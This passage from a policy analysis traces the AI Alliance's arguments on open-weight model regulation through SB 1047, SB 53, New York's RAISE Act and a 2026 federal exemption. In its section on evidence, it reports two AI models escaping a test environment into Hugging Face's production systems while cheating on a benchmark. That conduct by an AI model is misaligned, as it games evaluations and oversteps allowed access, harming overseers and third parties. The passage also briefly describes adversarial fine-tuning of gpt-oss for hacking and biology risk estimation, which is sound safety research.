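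This is hard to defend as a description of the amended bill. Lawmakers had settled the question of shutdown, set a cost threshold that excluded small developers, and defined a point at which responsibility passed from open developers to someone else. It would have been accurate to say only that developers would still be responsible for cheap modifications they couldn't control. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, made roughly that argument in August. It acknowledged that the amendments had addressed some concerns, such as perjury, but held that liability for models built on other models would still prevent companies from open-sourcing large ones.

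Brookings also accused some opponents of making false claims, for example that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use or could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Neither claim appears in the Alliance's September statement, which is too general to contain errors of that kind. Its weakness is that it doesn't identify which provisions the Alliance still objected to.

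### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a state law.

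In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open source, open weights, fine-tuning or a developer's responsibility for copies. He did express a general worry about curtailing innovation, which the Alliance shared with almost every other opponent. His interest in how people use AI also fits the "precision regulation" the Alliance had favoured since its launch. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the same point in June, when it complained that the bill regulated the technology and not its high-risk applications.

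Newsom's objection to the size threshold conflicted with the Alliance's aims. The threshold kept nearly all open-weight models outside the bill. A law that followed his reasoning and covered smaller models that were dangerous enough could have reached many more of them.

The Alliance was also one of many opponents of the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eight members of Congress asked for a veto in August, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. Some critics raised open source in particular. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that the bill's treatment of open models would have a "pernicious impact" on American competitiveness, CalChamber (2024) reported. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, feared further concentration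 of AI in a few large companies, according to its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024). Some of the Alliance's own members lobbied separately. Meta wrote to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Hugging Face signed a joint letter with Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI on 8 August. The Alliance does not appear in the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents from June.

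Newsom had also signalled before the summer that he would veto any bill that overregulated AI, so he may not have needed much persuading. He could have cited NTIA's July advice against restricting weights, but did not.

The amendments are better evidence that the open-source objections had an effect. The changes of 5 June dealt with shutdown and with the Alliance's central complaint in May, responsibility for other people's fine-tuning. Many people had made the same complaints, so the Alliance can claim only part of the credit.

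One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had called the bill "troubling" and argued that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. When Newsom announced the veto, he named Li among the researchers he was working with on AI policy. He also convened a working group on advanced models, which reported before California enacted SB 53. In a response published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener objected that the veto left the companies building this technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

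## The same arguments in Washington and New York, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. The AI Alliance replied on 14 March, less than two months after the president revoked the order behind NTIA's inquiry. The Alliance had written to NTIA in 2024 about how to measure risk, but its 2025 reply was mostly about economic growth and American leadership, and mentioned neither marginal risk nor NTIA's report.

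### The comment on the AI Action Plan

In the comment, "open" meant only that a model's weights were public under a permissive licence, so any benefit the Alliance claimed for open models had to come from access to the weights.

It cited three forecasts. Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, assuming widespread adoption over ten years. A decade of that extra growth would leave productivity about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. McKinsey put the gain to the world economy at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger, in an essay for the International Monetary Fund, thought AI might "massively boost productivity".

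But all three forecasts cover AI in general, both open and closed. Estimating how much of the gain comes from open weights requires knowing how much smaller it would be if firms could only rent closed models. If they would still get 1.3 of the 1.5 points, to use an invented figure, open weights would account for the other 0.2. In 2024 the Alliance wanted regulators to count only the risk that open models add, but unlike NTIA, it did not apply the same subtraction to the benefits.

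The Alliance's arguments about competition were more specific to open weights. A small firm can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one, and closed developers have to compete on price with a free model. The Alliance called this pressure on prices "likely" and cited a newspaper column. The effect is plausible, but the comment does not measure it.

The Alliance asked the administration to:

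- direct agencies not to prefer proprietary models, and rewrite procurement guidelines to prioritise open ones "whenever feasible";
- make permanent the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data;
- keep open models free of export controls; and
- retain enough expertise in government to work with industry on national-security risks, and pay for places to test models.

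The first request combines two policies. Telling agencies not to discriminate against open models is much easier to justify than telling them to favour those models, and the Alliance gave only a general appeal to flexibility, transparency and sustainability as its reason for the preference. The last request shows that the Alliance still wanted the government to study dangerous capabilities.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It recommended better access to computing power for start-ups and academics and further work on the NAIRR. It also recommended that the government work through NTIA, which had rejected a policy of promoting openness a year earlier, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The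 plan did not adopt the procurement preference. It matched the Alliance's comment on the NAIRR and on the general value of openness, but the administration had received more than 10,000 comments, so the match is poor evidence that the Alliance influenced the plan.

Export controls became a practical issue in 2026, though for closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Customers who had downloaded an open model could not have lost it this way, which is a commercial advantage of open models. It also limits the government, which could stop the use of Anthropic's models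 only because Anthropic still held the weights.

### The letter against New York's RAISE Act

On 10 June 2025 the AI Alliance Association, the coalition's trade association, wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature to oppose the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and report serious incidents.

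Much of the letter repeated the case against SB 1047. The Association argued that developers would have to deal with risks from "an indefinite range of downstream uses", although the people who deploy an open model decide how to use it. It warned that start-ups would lose access to good open models if large developers stopped releasing them, and that the state would lose business.

The Association's argument about liability is inconsistent. It complained that the bill would make developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent", but also that the bill's limits on responsibility depended on whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent the harmful use. Such a test protects developers from liability for harm they could not have prevented. The Association may have feared that courts would apply the test harshly, which is a reasonable complaint about uncertainty, but a different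 one. It also called these concepts "untested". That is true for AI models, but American courts have long asked in negligence cases what a defendant could have foreseen.

Three arguments went beyond the Alliance's statements on SB 1047. One was that training computation is a poor trigger for regulation, because developers keep getting more from less computing power and smaller models were already competing with the largest. The Association was correct about both trends, but acting on its objection, or on Newsom's similar one in his veto message, could bring more open models under the law. The Association did not propose a different trigger, and the obvious alternative, a test of what a model can do, would cover efficient open models that a computation threshold misses.

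The Association also dismissed the safety protocol, in which developers would document their safety measures, as "busy work" that would distract them from managing risks. It had already called the duty to mitigate downstream misuse infeasible, so accepting both objections would have left New York with very little to require.

Finally, it predicted that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state, and that developers would prohibit New York companies from using their free models. It gave no example of a developer planning to do so. Such a licence term probably wouldn't help a developer much either, because the people most likely to cause serious harm are the least likely to respect a licence.

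### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a law on the largest models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table's figures for SB 53 and for the fines in the original RAISE bill come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and those for the amended RAISE Act come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

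| Law or bill | Developers with the main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Those that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | 72 hours | $10 million |
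| SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million |
| RAISE, as amended | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report with each new model. The state can fine the developer for failing to publish a document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The law sets no particular safety standard, and it has no shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations need only publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

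The law does not exempt open models. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes weights has to publish the report too. But a developer can do everything on this list and still release its weights, which was not true under the version of SB 1047 that the Alliance attacked in May 2024. The requirement to describe protections against theft covers only *unreleased* weights, a limit the Alliance had wanted in NIST's guidelines.

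SB 53 is less clear about modified copies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included that request in its analysis of the final amendments, so the question of derivatives was still being raised after SB 1047. The question matters much less in a disclosure law. If a stranger fine-tunes a published model and causes a disaster, the original developer must report the incident after discovering it, but SB 53 does not fine the developer for the disaster.

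California also adopted a form of the marginal risk test. The governor's working group had recommended asking whether models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so its baseline is the world without foundation models. In the invented example of the amateur, that baseline would put the added risk at five percentage points, compared with one under NTIA's method.

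Both states dropped or avoided what the Alliance had found most objectionable, but kept size thresholds and compulsory disclosure, which the Association had also opposed. It is unclear how far this satisfied the Alliance. The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 lists it as neither a supporter nor an opponent. It may still have taken a position, since the committee's June 2024 list for SB 1047 also omitted it, a month after it had publicly criticised that bill.

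### The federal exemption of August 2026

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that brought the federal government back to testing models before release. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. Developers are to submit closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing, but open models made by US companies are exempt (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). Submission is voluntary, though executives told the press that skipping it would be risky.

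The public knows of the exemption only through unnamed people who had heard about the framework. The White House had not released the text by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an open question. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

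The case for the exemption rests largely on the gap in capability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best US closed ones. Officials who test the closed models should therefore see a dangerous ability before it reaches an open one. NTIA made the same argument in 2024 when it wrote of a "policymaking runway". Review could also delay releases and hurt US developers competing with Chinese laboratories that face no such review. The order lets the government have access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

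The case against the exemption rests on MIRI's earlier point to NTIA that nobody can undo a release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, has argued the same, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, and the exemption wrongly reverses that priority.

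The exemption is also oddly designed, because it changes the outcome only when a US developer is about to publish the weights of a frontier model, which is when a test would be most useful. The framework already applies only to models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so an open model that lags behind would escape review anyway. The exemption does spare smaller developers some doubt about whether their models meet a secret threshold, but officials could have removed that doubt by publishing the threshold or by exempting models below a stated score.

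None of these reports mentions the AI Alliance, and there is no evidence that it had a part in this decision. NVIDIA, which publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, had more visible access. Mitchell reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries the week before.

Many companies were making the Alliance's argument by then. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories include IBM, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not the AI Alliance. The letter was more open about the risks than most of the Alliance's statements. The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.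 They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

Three days later NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which builds open security tools and is separate from the AI Alliance. IBM, Intel and Hugging Face joined as inaugural partners, but NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* does not list the AI Alliance as a partner.

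### Evidence on defence and misuse

The new group's main example was an attack on Hugging Face that same month. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

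This is better evidence that open weights can help defenders than anything the Alliance offered in 2024, and it is good evidence. It is a weaker argument against restrictions, because closed developers could solve the same problem by giving vetted security teams access without the filters. The attacking models were closed, so the incident, which Axios described as a live test of Amodei's argument, shows that closed models can also do damage. It does not show what happens when capable weights cannot be recalled. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, quoted Gene Moody of the security firm Action1, who doubted that safety controls would last on models that people run themselves.

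The marginal-risk argument depends more on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones than on any single incident. The estimates that commenters gave NTIA in 2024 ranged from six months to two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. That figure is now over a year old, and an average can hide a larger gap in a particular skill such as hacking. If it is roughly right, the shorter gap strengthens the marginal-risk case for openness, because each open release adds less risk to what closed models already pose. It also weakens NTIA's plan to watch and respond, because the lead time the agency was counting on has shrunk to about three months.

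OpenAI researchers made one of the few direct attempts to measure the added risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on hacking challenges. To assess marginal risk, they compared the altered copies with both closed and open models. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, but might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models.

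The result supports the Alliance's view that regulators should measure before they restrict, and it shows that a developer can do much of the measuring before release. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the researchers scored the models on tests instead of observing whether real people could do more harm with them. The finding also applies to only one model from 2025, and small increases like the one it found over older open models can accumulate unnoticed.

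On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The Centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

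Marginal risk depends on how much extra harm occurs, so attacks can add to it even when, as supporters of open weights can point out, the techniques are old and the defences known. If an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts makes ten times as many, the number of victims rises tenfold without any new technique. The Centre's account does not establish how much of the rise is due to open weights. Some attackers were using resold access instead, and others would presumably switch to it if open models disappeared. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that would not have happened without open weights.
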